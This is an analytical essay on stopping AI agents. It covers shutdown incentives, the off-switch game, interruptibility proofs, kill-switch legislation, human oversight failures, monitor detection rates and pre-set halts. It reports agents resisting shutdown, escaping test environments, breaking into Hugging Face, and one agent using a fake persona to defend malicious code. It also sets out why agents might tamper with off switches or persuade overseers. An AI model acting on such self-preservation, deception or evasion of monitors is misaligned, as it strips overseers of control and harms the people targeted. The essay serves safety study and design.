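Confining an AI agent means closing every way out, because the agent needs to find only one. Computer security has always had this problem, but its attackers have mostly been people of roughly the same ability as the defenders. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's planning would take about 32 seconds of the captors' time. Vinge expected the prisoner to escape within a few years by giving the captors helpful advice that, when followed, would also set the prisoner free. This kind of escape is hard to prevent with tighter confinement, because people build AI systems in order to act on their output.

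In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treats limits on what an AI system can do as a supplement to shaping its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that nobody knows how to shape the goals of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and that governments should therefore stop anyone from building one.

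### Why most goals favor staying on

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. But a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're ...". A robot sent for coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way, so it does better if nobody can, even though it has no fear of death. The same is true of a machine trying to cure a disease or make money. Nick Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that some intermediate aims, such as survival, help with a wide range of final goals.

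*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains the problem in terms of reward, the score that a learning agent tries to maximize. If an agent earns nothing after a shutdown, it does better by preventing the shutdown when it expects to earn more than zero by continuing to run, and by turning itself off when it expects to earn less than zero. It is indifferent only if it expects to earn exactly zero.

Several researchers have tried to prove that most goals favor staying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes one such proof, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. In the proof, a patient agent in an unfamiliar situation can either shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. If a set of values makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of the other state means shutdown is no longer best. If both sets of values are equally likely,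 the agent will favor shutdown at most half the time, and with nine such alternatives, only about one time in ten.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all values consistent with an agent's training are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one, and an agent that has learned to honor shutdown requests may also honor them in new settings. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that how an agent would act under most rearrangements of its values is a poor guide to how it will act with the values it has.

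The informal argument also has a gap. If an agent's goals include respecting people's wishes, that goal can outweigh survival. The kind of catastrophe that would make people want to switch an agent off would also harm many of the goals an agent might have. In experiments, some leading models have resisted shutdown to finish a task, though clearer instructions usually reduced or removed the behavior.

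The argument therefore establishes a common motive, but not how often agents will act on it. The motive alone is reason enough to design pre-set halts that work without the agent's cooperation.

### The off-switch game

An agent has less reason to resist shutdown if it is unsure whether its plan is good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it does not know exactly what that is. It moves first and can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

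Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and the person can tell which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Acting yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. Waiting yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot gains 3 by leaving the off switch working, which is the expected harm the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

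The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of a good outcome at 99 percent, acting yields 9.8 and waiting yields 9.9. Human error can easily wipe out a margin that small. In this example, the robot gains by waiting only if the person makes mistakes less often than the robot's proposals turn out bad, which means less than 30 percent of the time in the first case and less than 1 percent in the second. The paper's illustration is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch. Designers cannot fix this by making the robot extremely unsure of everything, because it could then do no useful work.

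The example extends to a person who answers too late, a case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not model. Suppose the person answers in time with probability *p*, and the agent does nothing if no answer arrives, as in a system that fails closed. Waiting yields 7*p*. Acting still yields 4, so it is the better choice when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57 percent. An agent that wanted only to help would therefore have a reason to bypass a supervisor who answered half its requests in time.

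If silence meant permission, waiting would yield 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 3*p*, which is never less than 4. The agent would have no motive to bypass the supervisor, but every bad action the supervisor missed would go ahead. Failing closed prevents those actions but gives a fast and helpful agent a motive to get around the rule. The motive disappears when the possible harm is large enough. If a bad outcome were worth −100, acting would yield −23, and the agent would rather wait for even a very slow supervisor. This works only if the agent estimates the harm correctly.

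Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two reasons why an uncertain agent might still not defer. First, it may not value more information. An agent designed to give extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to ask, because the answer might mislead it. Second, it may misunderstand the answer. In one example, an assistant estimates that a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5. Asking gains so little that a chance of just over 1 percent of mistaking "yes" for "no", or the reverse, would make it better to book at once.

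The original off-switch game also assumes that the AI has no private knowledge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the person and the AI each see facts the other does not. The best plan for both can then be for the AI to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. Giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less, so it does not reliably help.

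### Proofs about agents that accept interruption

In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues described a wider ideal, which they called corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. In *Interruptibility* (2017), Yudkowsky treats interruptibility as one part of this problem. An interruptible agent must not learn from one interruption to avoid the next.

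*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, shows how interrupting an agent can teach it unintended behavior. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average. Because the robot treats the interruptions as part of its task, it learns to stay indoors, though nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

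Orseau and Armstrong proved that some agents that learn by trial and error do not learn to avoid interruption. One standard method, Q-learning, values each action by assuming that the agent will make its best available choice next, so a forced stop does not distort the estimate. Another, Sarsa, learns from what the agent actually does next, including what people force it to do. It therefore learns to avoid interruption, but a small change to the method fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that designers can make even an idealized learner, one that can master a very broad class of environments, safely interruptible.

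The proofs require the stop command to fail sometimes so that the agent has enough chances to explore, though it fails less often as learning goes on. Under the schedule for the idealized learner, after a million steps a stop command would still have about a 7 percent chance of failing at any given step. Repeating the command would probably work, but if a pre-set halt is meant to prevent a single irreversible act, there may be no chance to repeat it.

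The result also has two gaps that matter for present-day agents. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether it extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes one type, policy-gradient methods, as not safely interruptible without modification, and developers commonly use these methods to train language models. The proofs also leave out interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m. A good agent should prepare for these by leaving its work in order, which conflicts with acting as if no interruption will come. An agent that knows its own spending limit or expiry time faces a similar conflict.

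In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reached more pessimistic results about agents that know people can shut them down and are able to interfere. The first of three theorems holds that if such an agent prefers its shutdown button pressed or prefers it unpressed, it will try to bring that about rather than leave the button alone. Most of the proof's six conditions require only consistent preferences and planning at least one step ahead, but one is that the agent does not mind the act of tampering with the button.

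The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one. To do its job, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Pairing each possible short run with each possible long one gives 36 pairs. If the agent ranks all its options consistently, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it often has a reason to tamper with the button.

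According to the third theorem, patient agents will accept losses to prevent their own shutdown. If a fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step, it would also give up 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering those 101. Patience is part of what makes an agent useful for long tasks, so usefulness is in tension with willingness to be shut down.

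Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may want to eat something it finds in the street and still drop it when told to. A shutdown request gives an agent evidence that carrying on could do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to obey. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering, but doubted that anyone could confirm that the training had worked. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods it met in training, or find an opportunity valuable enough to overcome its reluctance. Thorstad's reply gives reason to think that disobedience in a catastrophe is less likely than the theorems suggest, but it does not provide the assurance Thornley wanted.

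Thornley has since helped to train simple game-playing agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad accepts that this removes one motive to resist shutdown but considers the drawback serious. In one game, an agent can press a button that extends play from two steps to five, which gives it time to collect more coins. An agent trained this way presses the button about half the time, however many coins it would gain.

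### Limits that need no consent

Supporters of boundary controls can reply that an agent's motives do not matter if it cannot interfere with the limit. Thornley makes the same point about MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and cannot stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. In the off-switch game, a gateway that withholds permission prevents the robot from acting at once. The robot must then choose between waiting, worth 7*p*, and switching itself off, worth nothing, so it waits even if the supervisor rarely answers.

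This reply holds only while the agent cannot interfere, and an agent may be able to interfere by influencing people. Thornley writes that a powerful agent might make promises or threats, offer misleading arguments and enlist other agents. Even if hardware enforces a spending limit, the agent could persuade the manager who is allowed to raise it. Outside limits therefore need protection from persuasion as well as hacking, such as a rule that a second person must approve any increase.

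A stop can work without the agents' agreement. Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from, as Perez notes, though those agents had already escaped their test environment. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that today's agents are far weaker than a superintelligence. That is a fair reply about future systems, but it is no reason for companies to drop limits on the agents they already use.

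A ban on building superintelligence would also be a limit set in advance, but it would apply to developers rather than to an AI system. Governments would have to define what counts as too capable, detect secret projects and agree on how to respond. The advantage is that they would be trying to outwit other people, which they have done before, and could act before the dangerous system existed. But a single country or company that refused to comply could make the ban ineffective, whereas a limit on one company's agent needs only that company's cooperation.

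### Objections to a switch required by law

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Thierer's concern is the government's power to stop a system, so it doesn't cover most of the access limits that companies set for their own agents. Thierer accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems. The article covers a bill that Congress members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, which would require shutdown capabilities and let the government order their use. Lieu argues the government needs this authority because AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions.

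The first objection is misuse. Thierer regards a government switch over any information technology as "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and cites the US constitutional protection of free speech. A government could shut down a chatbot shortly before an election because it disliked the answers, and claim it did so for security. Even a stop ordered in good faith can do harm. Perez points out that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure the riders, and suddenly halting software that a hospital depends on could do far more harm.

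However, the US government can already force companies to withdraw AI models without any such law. In June 2026, its use of export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users. According to Perez, the government cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic contested the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law that set out who may order a stop, on what evidence and with what review could therefore leave less room for abuse than there is now, though a vague law could leave more.

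Critics also fear that attackers would target the switch. Anyone who gained control of it could cut off every business that relied on the system without breaking into each one. According to Reason, the backers of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" gave up partly because central control could create a single point of failure. The starkest warning is the headline of a July 2026 Washington Examiner opinion article, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*.

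How serious this is depends on the design. The worst version would be a single button that let an official disable every major model. Under the bill as Reason describes it, each company would keep its own switch and the government would send the order. Companies that run models on their own servers can already withdraw them, so attackers have that target today. A faster, more standardized switch could still be easier to attack than an improvised one. Requiring two people at the company to confirm an order would help, but it would slow the response. Perez also recommends fallbacks that do not depend on AI, which would reduce the harm from both a malicious stop and a failed one.

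Another objection is that outside limits can give false assurance. Thierer predicts "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and then stop competing to be safer. For example, a company could pass an inspection by shutting down one copy of an agent in a laboratory, without testing whether it could stop thousands of copies working for customers. The Washington Examiner article opens with a scenario, which it treats as science fiction, in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. An off switch that worked through those servers would fail in that scenario, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

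A stricter test would answer part of this objection. Regulators could hold unannounced drills and measure how long the last copy takes to stop after the order. Without a requirement, companies would probably not compete much on this kind of safety, because customers can rarely see whether a stop works until they need it. But no drill can test for an agent that behaves well during drills and resists only in a real emergency.

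Thierer's last concern is competition with China. He compares AI with commercial drones, where the United States required years of approvals while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. The comparison fits a licensing system better than an emergency switch, which need not delay a product's release. The United States would also not be alone in requiring a switch. Perez notes that South Korean law provides for emergency shutdowns and that the EU's AI Act requires a means of stopping high-risk systems. But Thierer is right that American law does not govern Chinese systems. A US switch would not stop a model that a foreign company runs abroad, or copies of a downloadable model that people run on their own machines.

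## Can people respond in time?

People often respond too late, but slowness explains only some of their failures. In experiments, people with the request right in front of them have approved actions they should have refused. In recent incidents, some staff took days to notice a problem, while others noticed it quickly but decided it did not matter.

Ben Green described the general problem before AI agents were in wide use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Green also argued that the policies can do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who supervises it.

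*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* extends this to agents and argues that supervising them weakens the skills that supervision requires. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation. As a machine does more of the routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of the situation, but still has to take over when something unusual happens. The newer paper adds that developers often train and judge agents by whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may come to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

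The paper reports no experiment of its own, and this last step is a prediction. Some of the evidence it cites is indirect, such as early signs of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Experiments and incidents in 2026 provide more direct evidence and point to four causes of failure: too little time, too many requests, too little understanding and too much trust.

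### Too little time

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to stop its own agents in July 2026. It was testing how well several models could solve cybersecurity challenges with internet access and with the developers' safety filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. On the morning of July 28, security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

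But the activity had started on July 25, at least two days before the alert. A timeline in AISI's technical paper covers 34.5 hours for the most serious case alone (Willison, 2026). If staff had ended the runs in one minute instead of an hour, the whole episode would have been about 2 percent shorter at most. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor to watch this evaluation as it ran.

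OpenAI's account of the agents that broke into Hugging Face contains two more response times. In the first episode, agents took control of an internal software service. In the second, they got onto the public internet and from there into Hugging Face.

| Episode in 2026 | Start of activity to first alert | First alert to stop |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 25 to 28 | At least 2 days | Within 1 hour |
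| OpenAI, June 26 to July 5 | About 1 day | 8 days |
| OpenAI, July 8 to 20 | 11 days | About 1 day |

Three episodes are too few to average, and organizations are more likely to publish a timeline when something has gone badly wrong. But all three lasted days, far longer than it takes to press a button.

OpenAI has since limited how long its staff may take to decide. Under a rule it published on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the most severe alerts go straight to on-call staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's technical report adds a general goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, an agent could keep working for an hour after the monitor detected it. The faulty payment agent from the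 first section, losing $1,000 a second, would lose $3.6 million in that hour.

The rule's main strength is that staff can no longer let an agent run indefinitely when they cannot work out what it is doing. But the agent is paused only after 30 minutes, and it keeps running until then. Pausing first and investigating afterward would remove that gap, but would interrupt legitimate work whenever an alert was false.

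OpenAI also wants to take people out of the most urgent decisions. It is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if on-call staff do not answer, and its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". On September 2 it told two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). It did not provide the July incident logs that Congress had asked for, and Casar called the omission deeply concerning.

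Of the four causes, lack of time is where faster tools help most. An automatic monitor can read an agent's activity continuously, and a single command can end every run at once. Neither helps if the monitor misses the problem, because then the 30 minutes never start. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its own automatic monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts to detect each. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and 20 of them never. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI made the estimate after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar case.

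When harm spreads in seconds, as in the intrusion CrowdStrike recorded, better tools cannot let a person respond in time, because someone still has to read the alert.

### Too many requests

Requiring approval before each action removes the need to react quickly, but it can produce more requests than anyone will read carefully. After many similar requests, users tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue.

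Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of handling requests. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second had an AI model review the actions. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

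The group with rules did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action and about 15 points less than the AI reviewer. Yan's counts imply that the rules group stopped roughly 40 percent of the overreach, the AI reviewer 54 percent, and the people who approved each action 60 percent, which means that people let through about four in ten overreach actions even when they saw every request.

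This is only weak evidence against boundary controls, because most of the rules set no boundary. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to them during the day. The weak point was still a person's decision at the moment of the request, since people approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The experiment does show a practical difficulty in relying on ordinary users to set firm limits for their own agents, because most participants preferred to decide later.

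Fatigue is probably not the main explanation for these results. Eighteen requests is a light load, and the group with rules saw only about 11 on average but blocked less. Some participants may have liked the extra actions, since an action can go beyond what was asked without doing harm. The money and messages were also not their own, and people may be more careful with their own bank accounts.

A faster approval button would make this problem worse. Sending reviewers fewer requests should help if software can settle the routine ones reliably. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends automatic checks for anything that needs no judgment. It also suggests letting the agent finish a sensible unit of work and presenting the changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they fit. This could expose a harmful combination of steps that look safe individually. But the reviewer sees the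 work only after it is done, so the method suits a draft document or a code change better than a bank transfer.

### Too little understanding

A reviewer with plenty of time and only one request can still miss a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, and in others it contained either a defect that caused a visible failure or a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, clicks, heart rates and self-reported confidence.

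Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and many of those who missed them were highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, while others saw evidence of it but misread it. A supervisor who feels and looks attentive may therefore not be checking anything that matters.

Experienced programmers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers who use agents sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. This saves a lot of reading, but a test covers only what its author thought of, and a preset rule has the same weakness. Dhanorkar also found that developers do some of their supervising before the agent starts, by restricting it and planning the work with it. Many already combine live supervision with limits they set themselves.

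Misunderstanding also explains the eight-day delay at OpenAI. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the company's research systems. Staff correctly traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that were using the internal service to pass messages to each other. OpenAI reports that the staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. They had time to act, because the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems two weeks later. The staff knew roughly what the agents were doing but did not recognize how serious it was. Another team had seen similar behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not grasp its significance.

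The 30-minute rule might have led to a different decision. Its test is whether an alert is false, and this one was real, so staff would have had to pause the evaluation even if they thought the activity was harmless. The pause would have been required only if the monitor rated the alert among the most severe, and someone has to write the criteria for that rating into the system beforehand.

Better displays can solve part of this problem. People respond well to visible failures, so reviewers should catch more problems if the display puts failed checks and unexpected connections where they will see them. However, a display cannot show a silent defect until someone designs a test that exposes it. It is doubtful that more explanation from the agent would help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that explanations can be wrong, and that people may anchor on them or trust the agent more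 than they should. Displays also do little for reviewers who no longer know the work well enough to judge it. For them, the paper recommends regularly doing the task without AI.

### Too much trust

People often come to trust an agent because it has performed well. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they checked the system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. A third had become more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

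Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in 200 tasks and a proper check takes five minutes. A reviewer who never misses anything will spend almost 17 hours for each mistake found. If the agent improves to one mistake in 2,000 tasks, that rises to about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. Most people would stop checking long before then, and for low-stakes work they would be right to. But the rare mistake may do harm that far outweighs four weeks of someone's time, and by the time it happens the reviewer has lost the habit of looking for it.

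A faster tool does nothing about this, and a polished display may increase the trust. The more promising remedies change the reviewer's job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, so that they can compare the two. It also recommends moving people between tasks and choosing reviewers who gain nothing from approval. For example, an employee whose bonus depends on the number of invoices sent is a poor choice to review the agent that sends them. But the paper concedes that people tend to dislike systems that make them rely on AI less, so companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to leave such features out.

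### What people have caught

In the most serious part of the AISI incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly available program. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the proposed change while looking for projects to improve his résumé, and he posted a public warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless, then created a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to support that claim.

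Demir told Reuters (2026) that these replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." Demir asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which confirmed the suspicion, and the student did not back down. The program's creator then rejected the change for security reasons. The rogue agent had also run on an Anthropic model, so Demir had used one of the company's AI systems to check the claims of another.

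No automatic control at AISI had blocked the code, but AISI had switched off the filters most likely to stop the agent and had no live monitor on the evaluation. The case shows that people can catch something no one prepared for, but it doesn't show that they outperform working automatic controls. It also doesn't show how often people succeed, since a malicious change that everyone accepted might never be discovered.

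Still, the circumstances help explain why oversight worked here when it failed elsewhere. Demir understood code, had one change to review rather than hundreds, and had no reason to trust its author. Nobody had to hurry, because the code could do no damage through the program until the maintainer accepted it. The site hosting the program ensured this with a preset access limit that lets strangers propose changes but not make them.

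The agent responded to the warning by trying to influence the people involved. A less confident student might have apologized and withdrawn the warning. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. A reviewer who may face such pressure from an agent needs a source of facts that the agent cannot influence, such as a colleague reached by telephone or records it cannot edit.

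### What measurement would settle the question

A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If 95 of every 100 requests are harmless, a reviewer who catches every bad request still approves 95, close to the 100 approved by a reviewer who never reads them. Review time is a little more informative, especially if it falls while the approval rate stays the same, but a reviewer may also be getting faster through practice.

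An organization can directly measure how often reviewers catch harmful-looking requests by planting some in their normal work, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many each reviewer refuses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends such tests and suggests that a reviewer who misses a planted request could be given a break, a different task or more training. It also warns that the tests are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff.

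Tests that plant errors in an agent's work to see whether people catch them have to come without warning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied an interface by asking 12 employees of a large technology company to decide whether an agent's finished work was correct. That method can show whether an interface helps people who are already looking for mistakes, but not whether they would look on an ordinary workday after six months without a mistake. The planted errors should also include some that cause no visible failure, since people already do well on failures they can see.

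Showing that reviewers rarely miss errors requires more planted errors than any of these experiments used. If reviewers catch all 60 planted errors, their true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 5 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 planted errors with no misses. At one planted error per reviewer per week, that would take one reviewer almost six years and a team of 50 six weeks.

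For a person on the loop, the test should time the whole response. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on military AI in Eurasia Review, would include the time needed to confirm that the stop worked, since a control panel may report a stop while a helper agent keeps running. The article also warns against relying on averages. A team that responds in 10 minutes 19 times and in 10 hours once has an average of about 40 minutes, which would hide the most serious delay.

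The best test would randomly assign similar work to three arrangements: a human reviewer alone, a preset limit alone, and both together. It would run for months, so that fatigue and trust had time to build up, and would record both the harm each arrangement let through and the legitimate work it blocked. If the slowest human responses took longer than a given kind of harm takes to become irreversible, a reviewer could not be the main protection against that harm. If the combined arrangement let through at least as much harm as the limit alone, the reviewer would only be adding delay.

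## Can the conditions for stopping a running system be written in advance?

People can write workable stopping conditions for harm that a machine can count as it builds up, such as money spent or shares bought. Stock and futures exchanges have used such conditions for decades, with mixed results. In 2010 an automatic five-second pause came just before prices recovered from a crash. In 2012 a broker lost about $460 million after a 45-minute malfunction. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades piled up, but the limit didn't stop them because nothing enforced it automatically. Conditions are much harder to write for harm that no simple quantity measures, and a sudden stop can itself cause damage.

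### The parts of a pre-set halt

A pre-set halt has five parts. The first two form its trigger: a signal, which is the chosen measurement, and a threshold, the value at which the system must stop. The other three are a safe state, a mechanism that brings the system to that state, and a restart rule that determines when work may resume. The table applies these parts to the faulty payment agent from the first section.

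| Part | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Total sent in the past hour, read from the bank's records | The agent reports its own total |
| Threshold | $5,000 | An ordinary payroll run exceeds it |
| Mechanism | The bank's gateway refuses further payments | The agent can also pay from a second account |
| Safe state | Payments under way finish and new ones wait | One half of a two-part transfer has gone and the other waits |
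| Restart rule | An employee checks the waiting payments and resets the counter | The counter resets itself every hour |

People can misinterpret an accurate alarm. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, alarms correctly showed high pressure one night in 2014, but staff blamed a familiar drainage problem. The real cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers, as Perez recounts. High pressure had two possible causes, and nobody had arranged a measurement to distinguish them.

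A threshold with no mechanism to trigger the halt is only a warning, and people must still decide to act on it. A developer's promise to stop building a model if it becomes too dangerous is one example. Attackers may also target the mechanism. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

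The restart rule affects how much a halt saves. If the $5,000 counter resets every hour, the faulty agent can still lose $120,000 a day. An exchange can sensibly reopen after a few seconds because the pause may solve the problem by giving buyers time to arrive, but an agent with a faulty instruction will send the same payments when it resumes.

Aviation regulators require repairs before a grounded aircraft can fly again. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019 without setting a return date. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before returning to service. According to Perez, AI governance has no equivalent process.

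### Counters, dead man's switches and monitors

The simplest triggers count spending, time or number of actions. These counters are fast, need little computing power and give the same result every time, and the agent cannot change the total by arguing. But each counter detects only one kind of problem. An agent stuck in a loop may make 10,000 free requests without reaching its spending limit, while an agent that makes one enormous purchase has taken only one action. Designers can combine several counters, although each one they add may also stop legitimate work.

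A dead man's switch stops a machine unless someone keeps renewing permission. US law requires the blades of a walk-behind lawn mower to stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the handle. The equivalent for an AI agent is a permission that expires every ten minutes unless a supervisor renews it. This covers a case that counters miss, in which the agent is working normally but nobody is in charge of it any longer. It also stops the agent if the connection to the supervisor breaks. Railways applied the same principle to signals. Under an 1898 rule book that Perez consulted, a driver who heard a warning charge explode on the track had to stop, then go on cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

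A dead man's switch is weak because it checks the supervisor and not the agent. In the Waterfall train disaster near Sydney in 2003, the driver had a fatal heart attack and his body kept the pedal pressed down. Many trains now require the driver to release and press the control again when a buzzer sounds. A software switch can fail in the same way if a script renews the agent's permission automatically or an employee clicks "renew" out of habit. A faulty agent can also run for almost ten minutes before the permission expires if the supervisor walks away just after renewing it, so the switch needs a spending limit as well.

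For harms that can't be detected with a useful count, a designer can have a second AI model rate how dangerous the agent's activity looks and set a rule that stops the agent above a certain rating. This approach can detect gradual drift, in which a series of individually sensible steps leads to a violation. Perez cites a monitor that detected 94.7 percent of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That is encouraging, but the detection rate alone does not show how much harmless work the monitor would also interrupt.

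A rule such as "stop at a rating of 8 out of 10" is less exact than a spending limit because the rating is a judgment that a monitoring model makes while the agent runs. An update to that model could change which actions score 8 even if the rule stays the same. The agent's own words may also influence a model that reads them. Limits on countable quantities are therefore safer where they suffice, and monitors are best reserved for harms that no count captures.

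### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Trading programs acted faster than people long before AI agents did, so markets have the longest record of automatic halts. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss in about 20 minutes. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, from the trade publication FOW, summarizes the official findings. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund began to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

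The fund's program followed a preset rule to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders then traded the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume without bringing in many lasting buyers, so the program sold faster. The rule had tied the program's selling speed to a quantity that other programs could inflate. A cap on contracts sold per minute, or a minimum price, would not have had this flaw.

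Craig Donohue, then chief executive of CME Group, which ran the futures market, gives the timing of the last moments in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010). The E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and the last 6 of those points took five thousandths of a second. At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism paused trading in the contract for five seconds to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a given level. According to IFM (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but not complete them. Trading resumed slightly higher, and the price rose almost 4 percent in three minutes.

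One episode cannot settle whether the pause caused the recovery. Donohue thinks it helped, but he ran the company that owned the mechanism. A presentation by the two US market regulators, the SEC and CFTC (2010), also dates the rebound from the pause. The fund kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the original seller stopping. But prices had already fallen 5 percent in a few minutes, and bargain hunters might have arrived without the pause.

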